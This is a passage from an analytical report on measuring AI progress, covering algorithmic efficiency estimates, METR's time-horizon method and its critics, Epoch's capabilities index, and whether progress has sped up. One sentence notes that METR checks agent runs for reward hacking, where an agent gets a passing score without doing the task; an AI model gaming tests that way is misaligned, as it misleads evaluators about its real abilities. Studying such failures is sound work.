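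The extrapolation is the weak point. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 operations, while the 2023 figure assumes about 10^22, so the fitted lines have to hold across five more orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two slopes by up to 25% in either direction, the scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain, but the totals are sensitive to that difference. They also ran no experiments on data and left it out of the 3,360 figure.

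Much of the remaining gain may come from data. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han compared model designs from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 with datasets from the same era. In 2019, OpenWebText held about 9 billion tokens from pages recommended by Reddit users. By 2025, UltraFineWeb drew on the whole web and used a classifier trained to predict which pages would improve a model. They attribute most of the pretraining gain to data, but call it naive to conclude that work on models was much less important.

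Recent progress is also hard to explain by scale alone. *Is there "Secret Sauce"* found that compute drove most of the advance at the frontier. Compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, while shared improvements in algorithms contributed a factor of only 7.5. But in the Epoch AI review, Ho notes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Methods that help only as compute rises are very unlikely to have caused that improvement, and Ho thinks better data is the likelier explanation.

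*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives another reason not to dismiss fast estimates from inside companies. The distortion depends on how old the reference method is, so it will have very little effect when a company compares its current recipe with one from a few months earlier, at nearly the same scale. Davidson is guessing that companies measure progress this way. Public estimates that span a decade don't avoid the distortion.

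### Similar numbers for different quantities

Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that the similarity between published rates is a coincidence and should not reassure readers. He compares the 8-month halving time of Ho and colleagues with Dario Amodei's 2025 guess of about 4 times a year (a halving time of about 6 months) and the 3 times a year in *The Price of Progress* (about 7.5 months).

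On this account, the 8-month figure mostly reflects transformers gaining value as they grew. Byrnes attributes the threefold yearly fall in running costs to distillation, because small models improve whenever the large models that teach them do. Amodei's figure probably double-counts. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' peak speed, drops to 40% when it adds more chips because of communication delays, and then gets back to 60% with better software. The company could defensibly call that a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but an outsider who multiplies it by the growth in compute will count the same improvement twice. Byrnes estimates that, leaving aside the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, the core learning algorithm has improved at most 10-fold since 2018, or about 30% a year.

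Byrnes acknowledges never having trained a language model, but checks the argument against Nanochat, a recent small model by Andrej Karpathy. Nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. That is 600 times cheaper in seven years, or a halving every 9 months, which appears to match the usual rate. Byrnes guesses that the drop combines a 6-fold gain from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from hardware-specific engineering and 8-fold from data. If this is roughly right, the number of operations fell only 40-fold, or by a factor of 1.7 a year.

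Some readers replied that Amodei may have meant a 4-fold gain per year now and less in the past. Byrnes answered that any reasonable reading still implies an implausible gain of at least 3,000-fold in seven years. Other comments led Byrnes to raise the estimate for the core algorithm from between 3- and 5-fold to 10-fold. Byrnes also excludes reinforcement learning because its gains cannot really be expressed as efficiency. This is less convincing, because if reinforcement learning lets a small model match a larger one that has only learned to predict text, the saving can be measured in compute. Epoch AI lists an estimate of roughly 10-fold for early reasoning models on science and mathematics benchmarks.

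*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools estimates based on training and running costs into a single baseline, partly because the two rates are so close after adjusting for hardware. Pooling would be reasonable if the same improvements drove both rates, but distillation makes that doubtful, since it can make a given capability cheaper to run without making the best models cheaper to train.

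Ho accepts much of the criticism. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so a rate of 10 times a year would make the later model about a million times more efficient, even though their designs are not very different. Ho concludes that better data and scale-dependent gains explain a large part of what earlier papers called algorithmic progress. Ho's best guess for the combined rate, including gains from the later stages of training, is still 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

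### Combining efficiency with compute

The earlier example combined 5-fold annual growth in training compute with 3-fold growth in efficiency, so effective compute grew 15-fold a year and doubled every 3.1 months. *A Rosetta Stone* estimates that efficiency grows 6-fold a year, which raises the growth in effective compute to 30-fold and shortens the doubling time to about 2.4 months. Over two years, effective compute would grow 900-fold instead of 225-fold. Ho's interval for efficiency growth, 2- to 50-fold a year, gives doubling times from 3.6 months down to 1.5, without accounting for uncertainty about compute growth.

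Multiplying compute growth by the efficiency rate gives growth in effective compute only if both rates describe the same models and the efficiency rate holds at the level of compute in question. Using the catch-up rate of 60 with compute growth of 5 gives 300 times a year, which is not a real growth rate, because the catch-up rate comes from developers copying capabilities that others had already developed. *The Closing Window* (2026) quotes a single range of 3 to 60 times a year for the fall in compute needed to reach a given capability. Only the part of that range that measures frontier progress belongs in a calculation of effective compute. The rate of 3 times a year derived from falling prices doesn't belong there either, because it concerns running costs.

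When algorithmic gains depend on scale, the product can still be a fair description of the path developers followed, relative to the old methods. But it fails as a prediction of what would happen if compute stopped growing. The 15-fold rate suggests that effective compute would still triple every year, but part of that tripling happened only because compute was growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* works through an extreme case in which algorithms help only up to a limit set by training compute. In that case, capability stops rising soon after compute does, however good the algorithms become.

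Efficiency may also depend on compute because researchers need compute to find better methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that investment in compute spills over into algorithmic progress, so a slowdown in compute eventually slows algorithmic progress too. If training compute grew 2.5 times a year instead of 5, the combined growth factor would probably fall from 15 to less than 7.5, because the efficiency factor would shrink as well.

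## Timing the software tasks that AI can complete

METR measures time horizon in hours of human work, a unit most people can picture, unlike those used for training compute and algorithmic efficiency. That has made the measure influential. Nguyen and Fithian write that METR's chart helped prompt calls to slow AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

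### From task times to a time horizon

METR starts with self-contained tasks that a program can score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) used 170 of them. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks that take from a minute to about 30 hours. The other seven are machine learning research problems of about eight hours each. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a person 1 minute, writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a trading tool with custom code for graphics chips takes 8 hours. METR would count a bundle of a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as one-hour tasks, not as a single 1,000-hour task.

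METR then pays skilled professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. Kwa and colleagues drew on more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours.

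AI agents attempt the same tasks. An agent here is a model plus software that lets it run commands and read the results. METR now runs each agent six times per task, and its staff check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score without doing the task.

For each AI, METR fits a logistic curve, which relates the chance of success to the logarithm of task length:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

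Here p is the probability of success and t is the human time in minutes. A more capable AI has a higher α, and β is the drop in the log-odds of success each time the task doubles in length. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β). At p = 80% the odds are 4 to 1 and the left side is ln 4, or about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β).

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes on METR's version 1.1 tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons are roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which implies a β of about 0.6 and an α of 0.6 × log₂ 60, or about 3.54. With these values, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an 80% chance of success on a 12-minute task, 50% on a one-hour task and 23% on a four-hour task.

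The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon against release date. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later. Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes is 5.3 times as long as Sonnet's, which is 2.4 doublings, or one every 3.7 months. But two models are too few to rely on. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, and using its two ends instead of 320 gives doubling times of 6 months and 2.5 months. METR therefore fits the line to a series of models that were each the best available at release. It estimates the horizons without using release dates, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, so the exponential growth is an observed pattern and not an assumption built into the method.

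Among tasks close to its 50% horizon, an AI may succeed at some every time and fail at others every time. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the data. All runs of an AI on a given task had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Retrying a failed task therefore helps less than a 50% chance of success would suggest.

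METR does not publish horizons for 99% reliability, though these would matter more for work where failure has serious consequences. METR estimates that measuring them would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them flawed. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no AI could score above 98%, and every 99% horizon would come out as zero.

### From seven months to under four

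Kwa and colleagues tested 13 frontier models released from 2019 to early 2025 and found that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. They noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. In August 2025, Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 so far. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for expecting very fast progress, which could have meant an 8-hour horizon by then, over three times what GPT-5 achieved.

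In January 2026 METR released version 1.1 of its suite, with 228 tasks. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly to fix confusing instructions, scoring errors or tasks that were easy to cheat on. METR published doubling times for both versions over several periods, so readers can separate the effect of new models from that of new tasks.

| Models released | Original tasks | Version 1.1 tasks |
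|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

On the original tasks, the doubling time falls from 196 days to 109 when the older models are left out. Switching to the new tasks shortens it by about a fifth in the two later periods. Leaving out the older models accounts for roughly three-quarters of the total fall from 196 days to 89, measured on a logarithmic scale, and the change of tasks accounts for the rest. The split is approximate because METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models. It did not retest any models from before 2023, so the long-run figure for version 1.1 reuses the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

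The new tasks made growth look faster because they lowered the scores of old models and raised those of new ones. The first version of GPT-4's score fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214. METR thinks the added tasks probably cover a slightly different range of difficulty. The drop in the estimated doubling time from 165 days to 131 therefore partly reflects the change in tasks, not just a more precise measurement.

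*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, came out that November with TH2, a suite of much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

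A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is shorter than the 131 days METR found for models since 2023 but longer than the 89 days it found for models since 2024. By itself, then, it does not show that growth sped up again in 2026. The effect of the new tasks is also harder to isolate than it was in January, because the older tasks are too easy to measure the newest models reliably.

An earlier forecast offers a rough check that depends less on the choice of period. When Opus 4.5 led with a horizon of about five hours, a METR researcher calculated that the 2019–2025 trend would give somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes that forecast, which the researcher already thought much too conservative a month later. A doubling time of 3.6 months would have given about 50 hours. A working week is about 40 hours, much closer to the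 faster forecast. The new tasks could explain some of the difference between 20 and 40 hours, but that is a factor of two, and changing the tasks in January moved GPT-5's horizon by only 55%.

The difference between the two rates matters for planning. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend and estimated that the horizon would reach one month of work, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. Going from 40 hours in November 2026 to 167 hours takes only 2.1 more doublings. That would happen in mid-2027 at the recent rate and by early 2028 at the old seven-month rate.

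### Uncertain human times

METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in version 1.1 that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the other 26. According to Nguyen and Fithian, experts estimated the times for 29% of tasks in the whole suite, so estimates are far more common among the long tasks, which matter most for the best models' scores.

A main author of the original paper, writing for METR, replies that this barely affects the long-run growth rate. The tasks vary in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, so even an error that grew with task length would change the rate only a little. Whether GPT-2 had a horizon of half a second or three seconds hardly affects it either. But the author passes on a colleague's warning that systematic errors in the long tasks could distort estimates of the acceleration in 2025.

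If people actually needed half as long as METR estimates for the tasks that determine Opus 4.5's score, but the estimates for shorter tasks were right, the model's horizon would fall from 320 minutes to 160. The increase since Claude 3.7 Sonnet would then be 1.4 doublings instead of 2.4, and the doubling time would rise from 3.7 months to 6.4. Nearly all of the apparent speed-up would disappear. Over the whole period since GPT-2, the same error would remove one doubling out of about thirteen.

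In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reran METR's analysis, treating the time humans take on each task as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed more. Counting failed human attempts as well as successful ones raised the horizons by 28–47%, because a failed attempt suggests that a task takes longer than the successes alone imply. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people raised or lowered the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The analysis could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger engineers, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and could change the doubling time.

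How well people know the work makes an even larger difference. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some issues from METR's own software projects, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintain the code. METR's horizons use the times of people new to the project, and METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Using maintainers' times instead would make the horizons much shorter, but the doubling time would stay the same as long as the ratio between the two groups' times did.

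### A narrow set of tasks

The task suite soon becomes too easy to measure good models precisely. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the original tasks took contractors eight hours or less. Once an AI succeeds at most of the longest tasks, few failures are left to show the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%, so small differences in the results change the estimate a lot. With the original tasks, the upper end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the central estimate. Adding 17 long tasks reduced that to 2.3 times.

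Adding harder tasks solves this problem, but those tasks may not continue the same scale. Nguyen and Fithian note that the difficulty of tasks longer than 30 hours might rise steeply with human time or hardly rise at all. They also estimated each AI's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, their results almost match METR's time horizons. This suggests that the chart shows a real improvement in performance across the suite, even if the hours on its axis don't measure difficulty evenly.

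The selection of tasks may also favour AI. METR mostly builds tasks that models cannot yet do but might manage in a year or two, and all its original tasks are scored automatically. Developers use reinforcement learning to train models on many automatically scored problems. METR's author concedes that to completely avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would have to build more realistic training problems than the AI companies do, which is hard. If developers concentrate more of their training on work that a program can check, horizons on such work will grow faster than on other work, so the selection of tasks could affect the measured growth rate as well as the level.

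To test whether AI progress differs between messy and cleaner tasks, Kwa and colleagues at METR scored their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the agent works. AIs did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at similar rates on both. The team warns that its tests could detect only large differences in trend. Even the messier tasks were scored automatically, so the result is weak evidence about work that lacks automatic scoring. METR later found that success rates drop substantially when it judges the work as a whole instead of relying on the automatic score.

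The November update included work that depends more on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Performance is improving here too, with newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 rated "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But a few such grades are not enough to estimate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

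### Other kinds of work

METR has applied the method outside software and reports exponential growth in other domains as well, though the horizons differ widely in length. Horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models are poor at interpreting what they see. A METR author puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. Evaluators measure time horizons for cyber tasks separately.

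Doubling times can differ between sets of tasks even within software. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues with human estimates of how long each takes to fix. Growth was again exponential, but the doubling time was shorter than seven months. They suspect that the estimates are too low for the easier issues, which would make early models look less capable than they were and progress since then look faster.

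The method fails in some domains because the time a task takes a human does not predict how hard it is for an AI. METR found little correlation between the two for questions about videos, and Nguyen and Fithian cite a study that found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. OpenAI found no correlation between what a job paid and how often a model succeeded on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs. METR's author expected pay to be a decent proxy for working time and cannot explain the result. A government should therefore not assume that an AI with a 40-hour software horizon can do 40 hours of biology or legal work, or that its horizon in either field doubles every 3.6 months.

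### Delegated research at OpenAI

The most direct test of the trend is whether AI agents are completing longer pieces of real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) analysed tasks that the company's researchers had delegated to agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

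The logistic curve can convert this increase into a growth rate. The log-odds of success rose from −1.21 to −0.16. With a β of 0.6, that equals 1.7 doublings of the time horizon in about eight months, or one every four and a half months. This is close to the 131 days that METR estimated in January and well below the seven months in the original paper. The calculation assumes that the mix of delegated tasks stayed the same, which is unlikely. Researchers who learn what agents are good at will delegate more of it, which raises the success rate even if the agents don't improve. They may also delegate harder work as agents improve, which would lower it.

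The success rate depends heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run models. Two months earlier, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Agents can meet that definition and still fail at more than half of shorter tasks, because the definition sets no success rate and allows a person to direct the work.

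### Naam's critique

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google undermine the whole trend. He calculates that, at 80% success, the time horizons implied by METR's work are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. For AI 2027, a well-known scenario of very rapid AI progress, the ratios are 111 and 114. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend predicts.

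Naam's figures imply central estimates of the horizon for real work of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. He calculates that METR's trend put the 80% horizon of the best models at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's estimate and 177 times Google's.

Naam estimates the METR side of the comparison by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons, though he notes the objection that the index may not be the ideal measure. The 33-fold ratio implies an 80% horizon of about 6.6 hours for the models OpenAI used. If 50% horizons are still five times as long as 80% horizons, those models would have a 50% horizon of 33 hours, close to the working week that METR reports for recent models. The 133-fold ratio implies an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, and so a 50% horizon of more than 130 hours, over three times what METR reports. The ratio of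 33 is therefore credible, but the ratio of 133 probably overstates the gap.

One likely reason for the remaining 33-fold gap is that METR and OpenAI count human hours differently. METR's times come from people new to the code. If OpenAI's are for researchers who know their own projects, the same task will look much shorter. METR's comparison of contractors and maintainers suggests that contractors take 5 to 18 times as long, although it covered only a few tasks.

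Critics also told Naam that some delegated tasks may be impossible. METR confirms that a person can complete each of its original tasks, but a researcher can easily ask an agent to do something that nobody could do with the information provided. If 10% of the tasks are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and with a β of 0.6 that cuts its measured 80% horizon by more than half. If 20% are impossible, it has no 80% horizon.

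Impossible tasks alone cannot account for OpenAI's results. About 19% of tasks would have to be impossible to produce the full 33-fold gap, but agents would then finish about 72% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and they actually finished 46%. The model fits better if 10% of the tasks are impossible and METR's human times are 12 times as long as OpenAI's. It then predicts a 44% success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, compared with actual figures of 46% and about 12 minutes. Adjusting two numbers to match two results proves little about the cause, but it shows that METR's and OpenAI's measurements can both be right.

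The definition of success may also explain some of the gap. METR counts a task as complete when the AI's work passes an automatic test. A researcher may also want code that colleagues can maintain, or an answer to a question that the instructions did not fully spell out. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, applied a standard of this kind to six models, using tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models with the highest scores on its capabilities index.

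None of these explanations would account for slower growth in real-work horizons. If the share of impossible tasks and the ratio of human times stay constant, they shorten every horizon by the same factor and leave the doubling time unchanged. But Naam's evidence for slow growth covers only four months. METR's trend predicts roughly one doubling in that time, and a change in what researchers delegate could hide that much growth. Success on two-to-four-hour tasks rose quickly over the longer period from March to November.

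Naam's focus on 80% success does expose a weakness in METR's method. METR fits only two parameters per AI, so an AI's 80% horizon is not fully independent of its 50% horizon. Agents could be getting much better at hard tasks while still failing at a persistent share of easy ones, and METR's curve might miss this. That pattern would also reconcile OpenAI's rapid gains on two-to-four-hour tasks with slow growth in its 80% horizon. For work in which failures have serious consequences, the 80% figure is more useful than the 50% figure, and company data on real tasks are a better source for it than METR's curve.

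How much extra time governments have depends on whether the gap between benchmark tasks and real work is constant or growing. If the gap stays at 33-fold and horizons double every 3.6 months, AI would reach today's benchmark horizons on real work after five doublings, or about 18 months. That is less than the two years between the EU AI Act's entry into force and the start of enforcement against general-purpose models. If Naam is right that the gap is widening, the delay will be longer, but four months of data are not enough to tell.

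## Whether progress sped up in 2024 and 2025, and since

A few months of fast progress can come from a steeper trend, from a single jump followed by growth at the old pace, or from several good models that happened to come out close together. The difference is large for a government planning two years ahead, because a jump brings later capabilities forward by a fixed amount, while a steeper trend brings them forward by more the longer it lasts.

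### Telling a slope from a jump

Suppose capability y rises in a straight line, y = a + bt, until a date τ. After that date

y = a + bt + J + c(t − τ)

where J is the size of any jump and c is the change in slope. Soon after τ, a jump and a steeper slope look much alike. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a 5-point jump and an extra 8 points a year lead to the same score seven and a half months after the break. Only models released well before or well after that point can show which of the two happened. A single model settles little, since Epoch AI's 90% intervals for recent models extend about 3 points either side of the score.

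With any break date, the formula above will fit past data at least as well as a straight line, because the straight line is the special case where J and c are both zero. This holds even when the true trend is straight and the rest is noise. To avoid mistaking noise for a break, an analyst has to penalise the extra parameters or test each curve on AI models left out of the fit.

### How Epoch AI builds its index

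No single benchmark covers the whole period. Old tests are too easy for new models, and new tests are too hard for old ones. Globaia, a site that charts Epoch's data, explains that Epoch links them through models that have taken several benchmarks, which reveal how hard each test is compared with the others. By spring 2026 the index combined 37 benchmarks, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

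Indices of this kind assume that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Fitting the formula to all the results at once gives a C for every model and a D for every benchmark.

The ECI has no doubling time because the data cannot determine where its zero is. Adding 100 to every C and every D would leave all the predicted scores unchanged. The size of a point is also arbitrary, because doubling every C and D while halving every a would leave the scores unchanged too. Neither change affects the ratio of two slopes, so the index can show that progress was twice as fast in one period as in another, provided a point means the same at the top of the scale as at the bottom. That depends on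 the formula and on which benchmarks Epoch includes, and the data are not enough to establish it.

Epoch refits the whole index when it adds models or benchmarks, which can move old scores by a few points. In one version, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and GPT-5.2 scored 152.0. In a later version they scored 153.1 and 153.3, which reversed their order. Changes of this size barely affect a trend measured over two years, but they can easily affect one measured over a few months.

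### The 2024 break

The ECI has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI estimates a rise of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Straight lines fitted to the record-setting models in Epoch's data also show a jump in September 2024, when the line for reasoning models starts about 5 points above the line for non-reasoning models. That gap equals roughly nine months of progress at the slower rate.

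In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the change to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview. Epoch AI found that growth in the index sped up by 90%, from about 8 points a year to about 15, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. It cautions that scores for models from before 2023 are highly uncertain.

The method may partly explain the earlier date. The usual way of fitting a break requires the two lines to meet, so if there was really a jump in September, the fit has to place the meeting point before it. The two separate lines just described would cross in early 2024.

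But non-reasoning models seem to have sped up as well. Their best score hardly changed between GPT-4 in March 2023 (126.2) and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 (126.5), then rose by 11 points over the next year, to 137.6 for GPT-4.5. The average of 6 points a year combines a flat year and a fast one, and it depends heavily on GPT-4's score, which has a 90% interval of 121 to 130. If GPT-4's true score was near the bottom of that range, non-reasoning models improved fairly steadily and faster than 6 points a year. Either way, comparing 14 points a year with 6 probably overstates how much of the speed-up came from reasoning models.

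### Comparing curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares how well eight curves fit four measures of progress: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine learning problems. The simplest curve is a single straight line. Another uses separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, which allows both a jump and a new slope. A third adds a break at the date that fits best, but only if the better fit outweighs a penalty for the extra parameters. The others bend upwards, and the most extreme is a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date.

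Epoch fitted each curve to the models released up to a certain date and measured its errors on models from the following six months. It then added one more observation and repeated the test. The first cut-off was June 2024 for the ECI and January 2024 for time horizons. Epoch also prepared the data in four ways, in case the choice of models affected the result. One version used only models that set a new record, and another used only numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For a third, Epoch drew straight lines between successive records, because more frequent releases can otherwise look like faster progress.

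On three of the four measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Epoch already knew how well reasoning models had done when it separated the two groups, which probably gives this fit an advantage. Several of the upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well, so the test is much better evidence of a speed-up than of any particular growth rate. The lines and curves lead to very different forecasts, because two straight lines imply a faster but constant pace, while an upward curve in the logarithm of the time horizon implies faster-than-exponential growth.

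WeirdML V2 was the exception, as a single straight line fitted its results best, with no sign of a speed-up. Models taking this benchmark get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use external tools, a setting that developers have not recently targeted with reinforcement learning. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so its test could have missed a real speed-up.

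### Three explanations and the record of 2026

The simplest explanation is that developers found a better way to make models and that progress will stay faster. If so, scores should rise by a steady 14 points a year, and so far they have. The best score rose from 155.1 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a rate of 15 points a year. Epoch AI still put the trend at 14 points a year on 5 November 2026, though that figure predates Claude Fable 5.2, one of the two highest-scoring models since.

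Another possibility is that the gain came from scaling up reinforcement learning from a very low base. A stage of training that uses 1% of a developer's compute can grow fiftyfold by taking half of a fixed budget. After that, it can grow only as fast as the budget does. Progress would then be unusually fast for a year or two before returning to the old pace from a higher level. Even so, two years at 14 points a year instead of 6 would put models 16 points ahead, nearly three years of progress at the old pace.

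Many people who held this view expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. By November 2026 the ECI showed no slowdown, and METR's latest time horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months. This is evidence against the simple version of the explanation, but a fading gain from reinforcement learning could be hidden if something else sped up at the same time. OpenAI's models began to improve much faster in pretraining in early 2026, which is evidence that this happened.

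The remaining explanation is that benchmarks favour the skills developers train for. All three measures on which Epoch found a speed-up lean towards programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. The ECI and METR's time horizons also cover similar skills, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated measures would be. The record of 2026 suggests that benchmark training explains at most part of the speed-up, because OpenAI's models also became better at predicting code that was not part of any benchmark. Progress on work that is harder to check may still have sped up by much less, or not at all.

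### METR's study of Anthropic

Public data cannot show whether AI is now speeding up its own development, so METR studied the question inside Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the team could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

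METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes unreleased models. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same data give multiples from 1.1 to 2.9. The low end would mean almost no speed-up, so the choice of method adds important uncertainty that the confidence interval does not capture.

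#### Slope or jump at Mythos

Much of the public argument has been about Mythos, a very large model that Anthropic announced in spring 2026. At the time, Todd calculated that Mythos represented about six months of normal progress on Anthropic's index, achieved in two months. Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance or an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not repeat, and doubted that AI assistance could explain the jump.

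Later data make a one-off jump harder to defend. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that public models alone could fit a single step at Mythos, but that adding the unreleased ones rules this out. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But a jump could still be part of the explanation. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) replots METR's data and finds that they fit well with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. Fitting only a change of slope would attribute some of that jump to the slope, and so overstate how much faster progress will be from now on.

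#### One speed-up or two

When METR includes models from all developers, the speed-up falls to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the company's speed-up, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong that is still receiving new posts, has another suggestion. The break of 2024 was really a break at OpenAI, whose models then set the pace for the industry. Anthropic's own break came in late 2025. On this view each company roughly doubled its pace once, and Anthropic's recent speed-up might just be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning arriving later.

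Epoch's published scores allow a rough check. Each rate below is the difference between two models' scores divided by the time between their releases.

| Company | First and last model | ECI points per year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-4o (May 2024) | 2 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini (September 2024) to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 15 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 (August 2025) to GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 17 |
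| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 13 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 22 |

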